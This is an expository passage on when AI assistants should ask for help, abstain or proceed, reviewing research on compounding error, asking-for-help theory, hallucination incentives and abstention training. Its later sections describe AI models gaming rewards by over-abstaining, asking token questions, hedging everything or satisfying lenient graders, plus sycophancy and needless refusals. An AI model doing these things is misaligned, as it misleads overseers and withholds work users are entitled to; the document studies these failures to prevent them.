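Writing "not available" in the growth cell deals with the doubt about one figure, but the rest of the report takes dozens of steps, and a rule that works for a single answer can fail over a whole job. An assistant that was exactly 95 percent sure at each of 100 steps would meet a 95 percent confidence threshold every time, yet it would get all 100 right only about once in 170 runs.

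Much better odds at each step still aren't enough. If every step goes right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of 100 correct steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

To complete nine runs in ten without a mistake, the assistant would need to be right at each step about 99.9 percent of the time.

Requiring more confidence at every step causes the opposite problem, because the assistant will sometimes stop when its guess would have been right. If it does so at 2 percent of steps, a 50-step job has a $1-0.98^{50}$, or 64 percent, chance of at least one needless stop. An assistant that stops at 9:10 because it is unsure what color to make a chart could lose almost three hours if its manager is away until noon.

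### When steps are not independent

AI agents' mistakes cluster on particular tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports how an agent running GPT-5 did on tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

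Suppose four-fifths of quarters are routine, and the revenue assistant gets 99.9 percent of steps right in them. In the other fifth, after a merger or a change of accounting system, it gets 95.4 percent right. The average is still 99 percent, but about 73 percent of reports are now free of mistakes, rather than 37 percent. But nearly all the reports for unusual quarters are wrong, and running those jobs again would hardly help.

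Clustering also lowers the share of jobs in which the assistant stops needlessly. If all the needless stops fall in a fifth of jobs, and the assistant stops needlessly at 10 percent of the steps in those jobs, only about 20 percent of jobs are interrupted, about five times each.

Self-correction improves both figures. If the assistant repairs half of its mistakes before anything depends on them, the 37 percent rises to 61 percent, and if it repairs nine in ten, the figure rises to 90 percent. If it can settle three-quarters of its needless doubts by opening another file, the 64 percent falls to 22 percent. But a check that relies on the same mistake, such as the wrong dates for Q2, won't find it.

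### Keeping a mistake from spreading

The assistant should check its work at the points where later work starts to depend on it. Suppose each step has a 1 percent chance of error, a check takes as much work as two steps and catches every error, and a failed check means redoing all the steps since the previous check.

| When the assistant checks | Average work for a 100-step job |
|---|---|
| After every step | 303 steps |
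| After every 10 steps | 133 steps |
| After every 25 steps | 139 steps |
| Only at the end | 279 steps |

Spacing checks evenly is a rough substitute for choosing the right points to check. In the revenue report, the best point is after the first query and before the first chart. The assistant can then confirm that the earliest row is from May and the latest from July, and compare the total with the ledger. Comparing against the ledger is a better check than rereading the query, because the ledger doesn't contain the query's mistakes.

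Some doubts will remain after the checks, and the assistant should carry them forward in its notes. If it is 97 percent sure of the quarter and 90 percent sure that last year's total is after refunds, a claim about growth that depends on both is only about 87 percent likely to be right, assuming the doubts are unrelated. If the assistant writes only "revenue fell 6 percent" in its notes, a later step will treat the figure as certain. The assistant should also count a shared doubt only once. Ten charts that use the same start date share a single 3 percent risk, since either all of them have the right dates or none does.

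The assistant needs a higher confidence threshold for steps it can't undo, and its estimate has to cover everything the step relies on. Suppose a wrong email would do 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, so that the threshold is 99 percent. If the assistant is 97 percent sure of the dates, of the totals and of the recipient list, the chance that all three are right is about 91 percent, and the email should wait even if the manager has approved sending it. The risk also adds up across steps. If the manager accepts a 1 percent chance of an irreparable mistake in the whole job, and the job has five irreversible steps, each can carry a risk of about 0.2 percent. Backups and dry runs help by reducing the number of irreversible steps.

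When the assistant can't settle a doubt, it should leave out the affected work, as with the growth cell, and deliver the rest as a partial result. If it stops needlessly over refunds, the user is then missing a paragraph instead of a whole report. The title should mark the result as partial, for example "Draft: growth figure and refund commentary missing", and the assistant should list which tables it has checked.

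### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

None of this determines how often an assistant has to ask for help if it must almost never make an irreparable mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study the question mathematically. An agent faces $T$ situations in turn. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability that action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$ avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through the whole job is the product of the payoffs:

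$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

This is the $0.99^{100}$ calculation with a different probability at each step. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, so the product is exact even when the steps aren't independent.

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. As jobs get longer, total regret should fall to zero, and so should the share of steps at which the agent asks the mentor for help. This is stricter than ordinary learning theory, which usually requires only that the average loss per step fall to zero and so allows any number of disasters as long as they become rare enough. The agent also never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was, so it can learn only from the mentor.

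What it learns must carry over to similar situations. If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, the model assumes that for some constant $L$

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

so her action in one situation is nearly as safe in a situation close to it.

Even with this assumption, the agent needs constant supervision in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which it asks the mentor a question shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent would almost certainly cause a catastrophe where the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

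Their proof divides the possible situations, numbered from 0 to 1, into many sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly risky one, and asking about one section gives the agent no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions, each in a different section. It has to guess in the other 9,000 sections and is wrong about half the time. With $L=1$, a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

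The result changes if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn. The agent must know a class of policies (rules that assign an action to each situation) that includes the mentor's. The class is simple enough if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an opponent who picks the situations can force on a good learner. A finite VC dimension, which limits how many situations the class can label in every possible way, is also enough if the situations don't concentrate too heavily in one place. For example, an assistant can learn a manager's rule for who may see a report if the rule depends only on whether the figures are audited and whether the reader works for the company. If the manager had an unrelated reason for every recipient, the assistant would have to keep asking.

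Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of questions both fall to zero. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random from time to time, and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with her. This keeps mistakes rare. To keep any remaining mistakes small, the algorithm also asks before taking an action if it hasn't seen the mentor choose that action in a similar enough situation.

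A useful assistant must do its job well as well as avoid catastrophe, which it could do by never sending anything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that must do both, in a world where it can't return from some states and nobody resets it. The agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and it still asks for help less and less often.

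The theorems leave out much of what makes office work difficult. They assume the agent recognizes unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing method does. Two quarters of sales can look identical to the assistant even though a merger has made one of them confidential. The theorems also assume the agent sees everything relevant to its situation, which rules out cases where the manager knows something the assistant doesn't. Finally, they assume the mentor is always available, and their guarantee is only as good as her judgment. If she would have sent the figures to the wrong list, an agent that does the same counts as having no regret.

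The guaranteed rate of questions can also fall extremely slowly. In the 2025 paper, the bound on the number of questions grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation. Halving the guaranteed rate takes a job 16 times as long with one feature, and about four million times as long with ten. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, although starting the agent with existing data, instead of no knowledge, could improve the bounds considerably. Language models start with a great deal of knowledge, so these figures may be too pessimistic for them.

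### A guarantee for a whole task

An earlier robotics method allows a fixed failure rate in exchange for not requiring the mentor's rule to be learnable. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes this method, KnowNo, for robots that plan with a language model. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. The language model proposes four next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. Conformal prediction sets a cutoff for these probabilities. If exactly one option meets the cutoff, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

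A separate 90 percent guarantee for each step would be too weak, because only about 35 percent of ten-step tasks would succeed if misses were independent. Each step also changes what the robot sees next, so the steps don't meet the usual assumption that examples are interchangeable. Ren and colleagues solve both problems by treating a whole task as one example. For each practice task, they follow the correct steps and record the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. With 99 practice tasks, for example, the tenth-lowest of these values might be 0.15. If the robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15 at each step, the correct option stays on the list throughout at least 90 percent of new tasks.

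In tests on simulated and real robots, KnowNo needed 10 to 24 percent less human help than the methods it was compared with. The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the practice ones, the person chooses correctly, and the text describing the scene to the language model is accurate.

The guarantee is harder to meet on longer tasks. If misses are independent, a 90 percent success rate allows a miss at 2.1 percent of steps in a five-step task, but at only 0.1 percent in a hundred-step one. The cutoff therefore has to be lower, so more options pass it and the robot asks more often. The developer also needs complete practice runs with every correct step marked. Ren and colleagues used 400, which would be a lot to collect for a task like writing a quarterly report.

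### Stopping too soon and searching too long

Later researchers trained robots to ask questions, or built systems that ask the user about missing details. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, cite two such projects, by Dogan and colleagues and by Ramrakhya and colleagues, in which the robots tended to ask too many questions. Their own study concerns the robot's decision, before it asks anything, about whether it has enough evidence to answer.

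In one study, 50 people wrote 500 questions about videos of indoor spaces, and 32.4 percent of the questions lacked context that a robot would need. The study's benchmark pairs 1,636 questions that a robot shouldn't answer with 1,636 that it could. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models tested, abstained on 43 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 91 percent for humans. When several objects fitted the description, as with "the white cabinet" in a room with two, Gemini abstained only 4 percent of the time. All the models tested are from 2025 or earlier.

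Some of the robots had to move around and look for the answer. Ambiguous questions reduced their success in reaching the target from 77 to 61 percent, and they processed 43 percent more images. The average path grew by only 7 percent, but this average hides two opposite changes. Among 100 successful runs, 40 became shorter and 44 longer. In one example a robot gave up early, and in another it wandered through rooms that had nothing to do with the question. (The paper also reports an effect size that would require every path in one group to be longer than every path in the other. The 40 shorter runs rule this out, so its statistics need some caution.)

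Instructions about when to abstain mostly replaced too little abstention with too much. With detailed instructions, an exploring robot abstained on 99.5 percent of unanswerable questions, but only half of its abstentions were correct. Since half of the questions were unanswerable, a robot that declined every question would have done equally well. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) raised another model's scores. But when Wu and colleagues replaced the images with random ones, its ability to spot unanswerable questions barely changed, because it had learned which wordings usually called for abstention and had not learned to check the images.

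The revenue assistant must decide how long to search for last year's ledger. If opening each folder delays the report by three minutes, and finding the ledger would save the manager an hour, another folder is worth opening if the chance that it contains the ledger is above 5 percent. The assistant should therefore keep looking after the first empty folder, but it shouldn't delay the report by reading the entire archive to fill a single cell.

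### When a sub-agent abstains

On a large job, one AI process often hands work to others, and doubts can be lost in the handoff. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant for merchants at the e-commerce company Shopify, in which a coordinator running Claude Sonnet 4.6 passes requests to smaller, specialized sub-agents. When a merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50, the sub-agent had no access to gender or age. It instead searched for customers tagged "male" and "30-50 years old" and found nobody, so the assistant told the merchant that no such customers existed. The query had run without an error, so the coordinator had no sign that anything was wrong.

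Xie and colleagues trained the sub-agents to return a reason when they couldn't do the work. The request may be ambiguous, lack a necessary detail, need an ability the sub-agent doesn't have, or belong with a different sub-agent. The coordinator can then ask the merchant, explain the limit or send the request elsewhere. In one case, a merchant wanted a list of people who had visited the store several times but never bought anything. The original sub-agent listed everyone who had never bought anything, regardless of how often they had visited. The retrained one identified the sub-agent that could tag repeat visitors, and the coordinator used those tags to build the right list.

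The share of correct responses from the sub-agents rose from 68.5 to 78.9 percent. Describing the four reasons in the prompt, without the training, raised it only to 70.5 percent. Almost all of the gain came from the sub-agent that builds customer lists, which needed to abstain on about 24 percent of requests. The sub-agent that answers questions about shop performance seldom needed to abstain, and its results hardly changed. In a separate test on 2,000 real requests, human experts rated 84 percent of the new system's sessions successful, compared with 71.5 percent of the old system's.

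The experts also found that 93 percent of the abstentions were justified, but that the sub-agents abstained in only 70 percent of the cases that called for it. If 24 percent of requests call for abstention and the sub-agent misses 30 percent of those, a job with ten independent requests has about a 52 percent chance of containing at least one answer where the sub-agent should have abstained. The coordinator therefore still needs its own checks. Xie and colleagues tested only one business, and the results may differ where requests fail for other reasons.

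### How much work to hand over at once

The reliability a manager needs also limits how long a task she can safely delegate. METR estimates this limit by timing human experts on each task and fitting a curve that predicts an AI agent's success rate from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent works, because agents are often several times faster than people.

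In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), which relays a post by Ethan Mollick, puts the 80 percent horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 therefore makes the longest suitable task less than a fifth as long.

METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The last three rows below are only extrapolations from a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two known points, with the first treated as exactly 16 hours.

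| Required success rate | Longest suitable task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | about 70 minutes |
| 95% | about 30 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |

If failures occurred at a constant rate per hour of work, a model that completes 16-hour tasks 50 percent of the time would complete tasks of about five hours 80 percent of the time. The actual length at 80 percent is lower, at three hours. This fits the clustering of failures in METR's results, where agents always fail some tasks that are no longer than others they always pass.

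The shortest times in the table are the least certain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Cutting a half-hour task to five minutes may therefore barely improve reliability. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus) objects that a graph of 50 percent success doesn't measure reliable performance. That is right about a single unchecked run, although METR has found similar growth at 50 and 80 percent success and expects the same at higher rates.

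METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, because the best models now solve some of the hardest ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's range for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, already ran from 5 to 66 hours. The human times are uncertain too. According to ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a systematic error in them as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 3-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 80 minutes to 7 hours, but the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons would stay roughly the same.

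METR has since changed its tests. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that models are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a new set of much longer, more open-ended tasks. Models were weaker where the work needed judgment, and when METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The May figures come from tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. They probably understate what newer models can do on such tasks, but a request for "the Q2 revenue report" leaves gaps in the instructions that the tests were designed to avoid.

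A manager who wants an 80 percent chance of success should give an agent about three hours of work at a time. Splitting a 16-hour job into five such parts doesn't help by itself, because all five would succeed only about a third of the time. If she checks each part and sends back the failures, each part takes 1.25 attempts on average, assuming a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Retrying won't help on tasks that the agent always fails, so after two failures she should probably do that part herself.

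## Training assistants to ask and to abstain

A manager who checks each part of a job finds mistakes only after the assistant has made them. She would lose less time if the assistant had learned to ask about the quarter and leave the growth cell blank. Developers can train assistants to do this, but the usual ways of training language models teach them to fill in the cell.

### Why ordinary training produces guesses

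In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. In post-training, it attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts it to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining produces confident falsehoods even if the text contains no mistakes, and that post-training fails to remove them.

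The argument about pretraining compares writing true statements with recognizing them. In the test set, half the statements are true and half are errors chosen at random from $E$ possible errors. A statement is counted as true if the model gives it a probability above $1/E$. If this rule misclassifies a share $m$ of the statements, the model will generate errors at a rate of at least roughly $2m$.

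The factor of 2 appears because $2m$ is the share of errors the test accepts plus the share of truths it rejects. The model gives each accepted error a probability above $1/E$, so it must generate accepted errors at least as often as their share of all errors. The rejected truths are statements to which the model gives a low probability. A well-calibrated model generates low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the text. Because possible errors far outnumber truths, nearly all the low-probability statements it generates are errors.

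The test does badly on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays or a small company's quarterly revenue. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. By contrast, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, notes that recurring patterns such as grammar don't cause unavoidable errors.

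The model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than abstaining. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among the prominent tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues point out a similar problem with questions to the user, since an ordinary coding test gives an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly the same score as one that would have asked.

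Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main tests are scored. They doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination can outweigh the many that reward guessing.

### Objections to the grading argument

Vempala calls the research "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The argument shows which behavior a score favors, but developers don't have to train on leaderboard scores. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that training on human preferences has reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

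In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report an experiment suggesting that the reward does matter. They trained one set of copies of Qwen3-14B with a reward of 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, and another set with a reward that scored a wrong answer below abstaining. On new trivia questions with a penalty for mistakes, the first set averaged about −13 points per 100 questions and the second about +3. Always abstaining would have scored 0.

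A penalty for wrong answers gives the model a reason to abstain when it is unsure, but doesn't help it identify which of its answers are wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rightly argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But a model that abstains only when it is uncertain will still give false answers it is confident about.

The right penalty for a wrong answer also depends on how the model will be used, but a public test has to choose one penalty or state a different one with each question. Stating the penalty works only if models respond to it, and the small models that Moon tested mostly didn't. The grading argument explains why developers should stop rewarding guesses, but not most of how to teach models to abstain well.

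### Pleasing the person who gives the rating

Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and a rater can unintentionally reward a guess. Suppose a rater gives 1 to a report that looks complete, 0 to one in which she finds an error, and 0.5 to one that leaves a figure blank. If the assistant invents a growth figure that has a 20 percent chance of being right, and she catches 30 percent of wrong figures, the report scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76 on average. Leaving the figure blank would score higher only if she caught more than 62.5 percent of wrong figures.

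Ratings can reward agreement in the same way, which produces sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than other people did. Participants in their experiments rated the sycophantic replies as better and had more trust in the model that gave them. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would make it more sycophantic.

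In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

If the manager writes that sales grew 8 percent, training an assistant to please her encourages it to repeat that number. The developer can counter this by giving raters the ledger and time to check it, but each rating then takes far longer, so the developer gets fewer of them.

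### Penalizing wrong answers

The developer doesn't need a rater when a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model tries each question several times, the program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for saying "I don't know". On mathematics problems, the size of this reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. A moderate reward reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

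A penalty can also have no effect, because many training methods compare each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same question. Terven and colleagues use a score that gives $1-\tau$ for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the model should answer when its chance of being right is above $\tau$. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.85, and the model makes four attempts at a question, one right and three wrong. The right one scores 0.15 and the others −0.85, a difference of 1 point. With no penalty, the right one would score 1 and the others 0, which is the same difference. The penalty cancels out because it lowers the score of every answer equally.

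If the model abstains in one of the four attempts, answers correctly in another and is wrong in two, the abstention scores 0.52 above the average of the other three with the penalty and 0.33 below it without. The model can therefore learn from the penalty only if it already abstains sometimes. Developers can get it to do so by first training it on written examples of good abstentions.

### Rewarding honest confidence

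A developer can also have the assistant report how sure it is, and reward it for reporting accurately. Let $p$ be its actual chance of being right and $q$ the confidence it reports, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is $(q-y)^2$, and lower is better. Its average is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The assistant controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when $q=p$, so it does best by reporting its true confidence. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

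Suppose the assistant is 70 percent sure that the accounting year starts in February. Reporting 70 percent gives an average score of 0.21 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for reporting 50 percent and 0.30 for reporting 100 percent. A simpler reward might be $q$ for a right answer and $1-q$ for a wrong one. Reporting 70 percent would then give an average reward of 0.58 and reporting 100 percent would give 0.70, so this reward would train the assistant to exaggerate its confidence.

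The Brier score rewards accurate confidence even when the answers are useless. An assistant could state that the accounting year starts on 30 February, report 0 percent confidence and get a perfect score. The developer can prevent this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracting the Brier score in both cases. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right and the assistant reports confidence $q$, the average reward is $p^2-(q-p)^2$. The assistant therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its confidence honestly.

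On trivia questions, Qwen3-14B's raw estimates of how likely its answers were to be right had a Brier score of 0.314, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by reporting 50 percent every time. Correcting the estimates with 500 graded questions lowered the score to 0.189.

### Teaching a model to say what is missing

The manager needs to know why a cell is blank. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model to abstain from unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. In one of their examples, the model has to find $x^2+y$, but the problem never defines $y$.

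They first trained the model on 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30 percent of which had no answer. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were as follows.

| Model's response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
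| "I don't know" with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

On the researchers' own test, the model abstained on 68 percent of unanswerable questions, up from 9 percent, compared with 52 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. It gave the right explanation for 55 percent of these questions, up from less than 1 percent. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49 to 57 percent, while its needless abstentions rose slightly, from 19 to 20 percent.

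Much of this improvement didn't require reinforcement learning. When Liang and colleagues gave the untrained model five examples in its prompt, including one unanswerable question, it abstained on 59 percent of unanswerable questions and explained 44 percent correctly. Their test also uses the same collections as the first round of training. On Abstain-QA, which wasn't used in training, abstention rose only from 30 to 40 percent.

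The reward also trains a model to abstain only when a question lacks needed information. On an answerable question, a wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1, so a model that knows it can't solve the problem should still guess. A model that would have an even chance of solving the question if it were answerable should abstain only when it is more than 60 percent sure that something is missing. An assistant trained this way might notice that last year's report doesn't explain how it treated refunds, but it would have no reason to leave a figure blank when it hasn't found the ledger that contains it.

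### Rewarding useful questions

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to ask questions using the `ask_human` tool from HiL-Bench. Ask-F1, their score for asking, is available only after the task ends, so it doesn't show which questions helped. They replaced it with a shaped reward, which gives feedback during the task. Each question that targets a planted gap adds 0.3, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracts 0.1. At the end, the share of gaps the model found is added to the reward.

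On a task with four gaps, finding all four with four questions earns 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2, and asking nothing earns 0. Completing the task adds nothing to the reward.

The researchers trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each kind. On new tasks of the kind it had trained on, each version found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and completed more tasks. Each version also got better at asking questions on the other kind of task, but by less.

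Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone. The transfer supports this, since knowing the details of a school database doesn't help with repairing software. But every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so a general habit of asking several specific questions would also transfer. Testing the model on complete requests could distinguish the two explanations. The test set also has only 30 tasks, so one extra success raises the pass rate by more than 3 points.

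*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewarding only the final result would teach a model to ask questions. In its Ask-to-Act task, a simulated robot receives an instruction such as "bring the cup", finds several cups and has to work out which one the user means. It can ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, size or location. A language model with access to the correct answer judges whether each question helps narrow the choice.

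| Reward | Success in new homes | Success on harder ambiguities |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 0% | 0% |
| Finishing each stage, such as picking up the right cup | 35% | 17% |
| Finishing the task and its stages, and asking useful questions | 90% | 65% |

With the first reward, the robot never asked a question and never succeeded. It had to explore, ask, pick up the right object and deliver it before it got any reward, and early in training it almost never did all of that by chance. Long office tasks have the same problem, because an assistant can't easily learn from a reward for the finished report that its question at the second action made the difference.

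The successful robot still asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary in new homes, although it lost points for every question beyond the minimum. When Ramrakhya and colleagues allowed up to four extra questions without a penalty, success rates rose further. Developers can therefore set how much the robot asks, but users may have to answer more questions to get the right cup.

### Training the answerer or a separate selector

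A developer can also leave the assistant as it is and train a second component to decide which of its answers the user sees. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared this approach with training the model itself, again using Qwen3-14B. They used reinforcement learning with the penalty score to train the model to answer or abstain. Separately, they trained an add-on to the model, called a selector, on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. The selector estimates the chance that an answer is right, and the system withholds the answer if that chance is below the threshold.

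They also tested a filter that needs little compute. It uses the original model's own estimate, corrected using 500 marked questions. The table gives average scores, in points per 100 questions, for thresholds of 65 and 85 percent, which the reinforcement learning had not used. TriviaQA and NQ-Open are sets of short factual questions, but all the training and correction used TriviaQA.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among answers | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong among answers | Score |
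|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79% | 43% | −14.1 | 57% | 74% | −27.9 |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 28% | 22% | +0.9 | 10% | 49% | −2.3 |
| Cheap filter | 20% | 23% | +2.4 | 11% | 64% | −3.1 |
| Selector | 31% | 15% | +4.2 | 10% | 43% | −1.2 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and got fewer of them wrong. Reinforcement learning did much better than a prompt alone but didn't beat the filter, and its results varied between runs. Matching the penalty to the requested threshold, instead of keeping it fixed, gained 5.1 and 7.5 points in two runs and lost 1.9 in the third. These runs used only 504 questions, so they don't show that longer training would fail.

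On NQ-Open, every method scored below 0. The selector still ranked a right answer above a wrong one 79 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the original model. But its probabilities were too high. With the threshold at 65 percent, only 54 percent of the answers it released were right.

Part of the shortfall comes from the grading, which required an exact match with a listed answer. A reviewer checked 150 responses with ChatGPT's help and found that 40 marked as wrong were correct. After those corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open was −0.4, close enough to 0 that it may break even. A developer could correct the probabilities again using graded answers from the new source, but the experiment didn't test this. For the revenue assistant, somebody would have to grade answers about the company's own records.

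A selector is also easier to replace than a trained model. Each selector took less than 40 minutes to train, compared with about two hours for each reinforcement learning run. However, a selector adds a checking step to every answer, and it can only hold back an answer, so it can't ask the manager which quarter she means.

### How a model can game each reward

A model that earns credit for abstaining can abstain too often. Liang and colleagues trained their model with a penalty for needless abstention, and it abstained on 20 percent of answerable questions and answered 32 percent of unanswerable ones. Without the penalty, those figures were 36 percent and 18 percent. Suppose 90 of a manager's 100 questions have answers. The penalty then prevents about 14 needless abstentions and adds between one and two invented answers, which is worthwhile unless an invented answer is at least about ten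 times as harmful as a needless blank.

A reward for asking can lead an assistant to ask questions just to collect the reward. In HiL-Bench's training, when a task has four gaps, each new gap found adds 0.55 to the total reward, including its share of the final reward. A question that misses subtracts 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a new gap is above about 15 percent. An assistant that finds all four gaps with fourteen questions gets 1.2, and one that finds two gaps with two questions gets 1.1. Ask-F1 gives the first assistant 44 percent and the second 67 percent, so the shaped reward doesn't fully keep the protection against excessive questions that Ask-F1 was meant to provide.

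Raising the penalty for a miss to 0.5 would discourage most token questions, because a question would need about a 48 percent chance of hitting a gap to be worth asking. But a model early in training, whose questions hit a gap only a quarter of the time, would learn to stop asking before it learned to ask well. The developer could start with a small penalty and raise it as the model improves. The developer would also need to include complete requests, on which every question loses points.

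Hedging on everything is harder to penalize. If raters like modest answers, an assistant can add "this figure may be inaccurate" to every line of the report, and the manager then can't tell the doubtful July figure from the audited ones. Developers can detect this by having the assistant state its confidence as a number. On the earlier test with 60 easier questions and 40 hard ones, an assistant that reported 74 percent throughout would have an average Brier score of 0.192. Reporting 90 percent on the easier questions and 50 percent on the hard ones would improve its score to 0.154. Developers can only compute this score for claims that have been marked right or wrong, which excludes most of the commentary in a report.

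A model can also learn to satisfy the program that grades it. A lenient judge might accept "the question lacks necessary information" as an explanation for any unanswerable question. Liang and colleagues trained with a strict judge to make this harder, but a strict judge also rejects some good explanations that are worded differently from the reference answer.

### Assistants trained in assistance games

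An assistance game needs no separate reward for asking, because the assistant shares the person's payoff. A token question earns nothing.

Until recently, researchers could solve such games only in very small examples. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant in the video game Minecraft to help a person build a structure without being told which one, out of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. The assistant predicts what the person will do next and what she is trying to build, and plans its own moves accordingly. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning, and people who worked with it needed fewer actions to finish.

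This is good evidence that the approach can work beyond toy problems. But the assistant learns the goal by watching the person build, so the experiment doesn't test whether it asks questions in words at the right time. The training also relies on a large supply of example goals, a model of how people behave and a program that checks whether each block is in the right place. A developer training the revenue assistant this way would need a realistic simulation of the manager, including her late replies and changes of mind, and a way to score the report as she would.

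## Why these rules are hard to enforce

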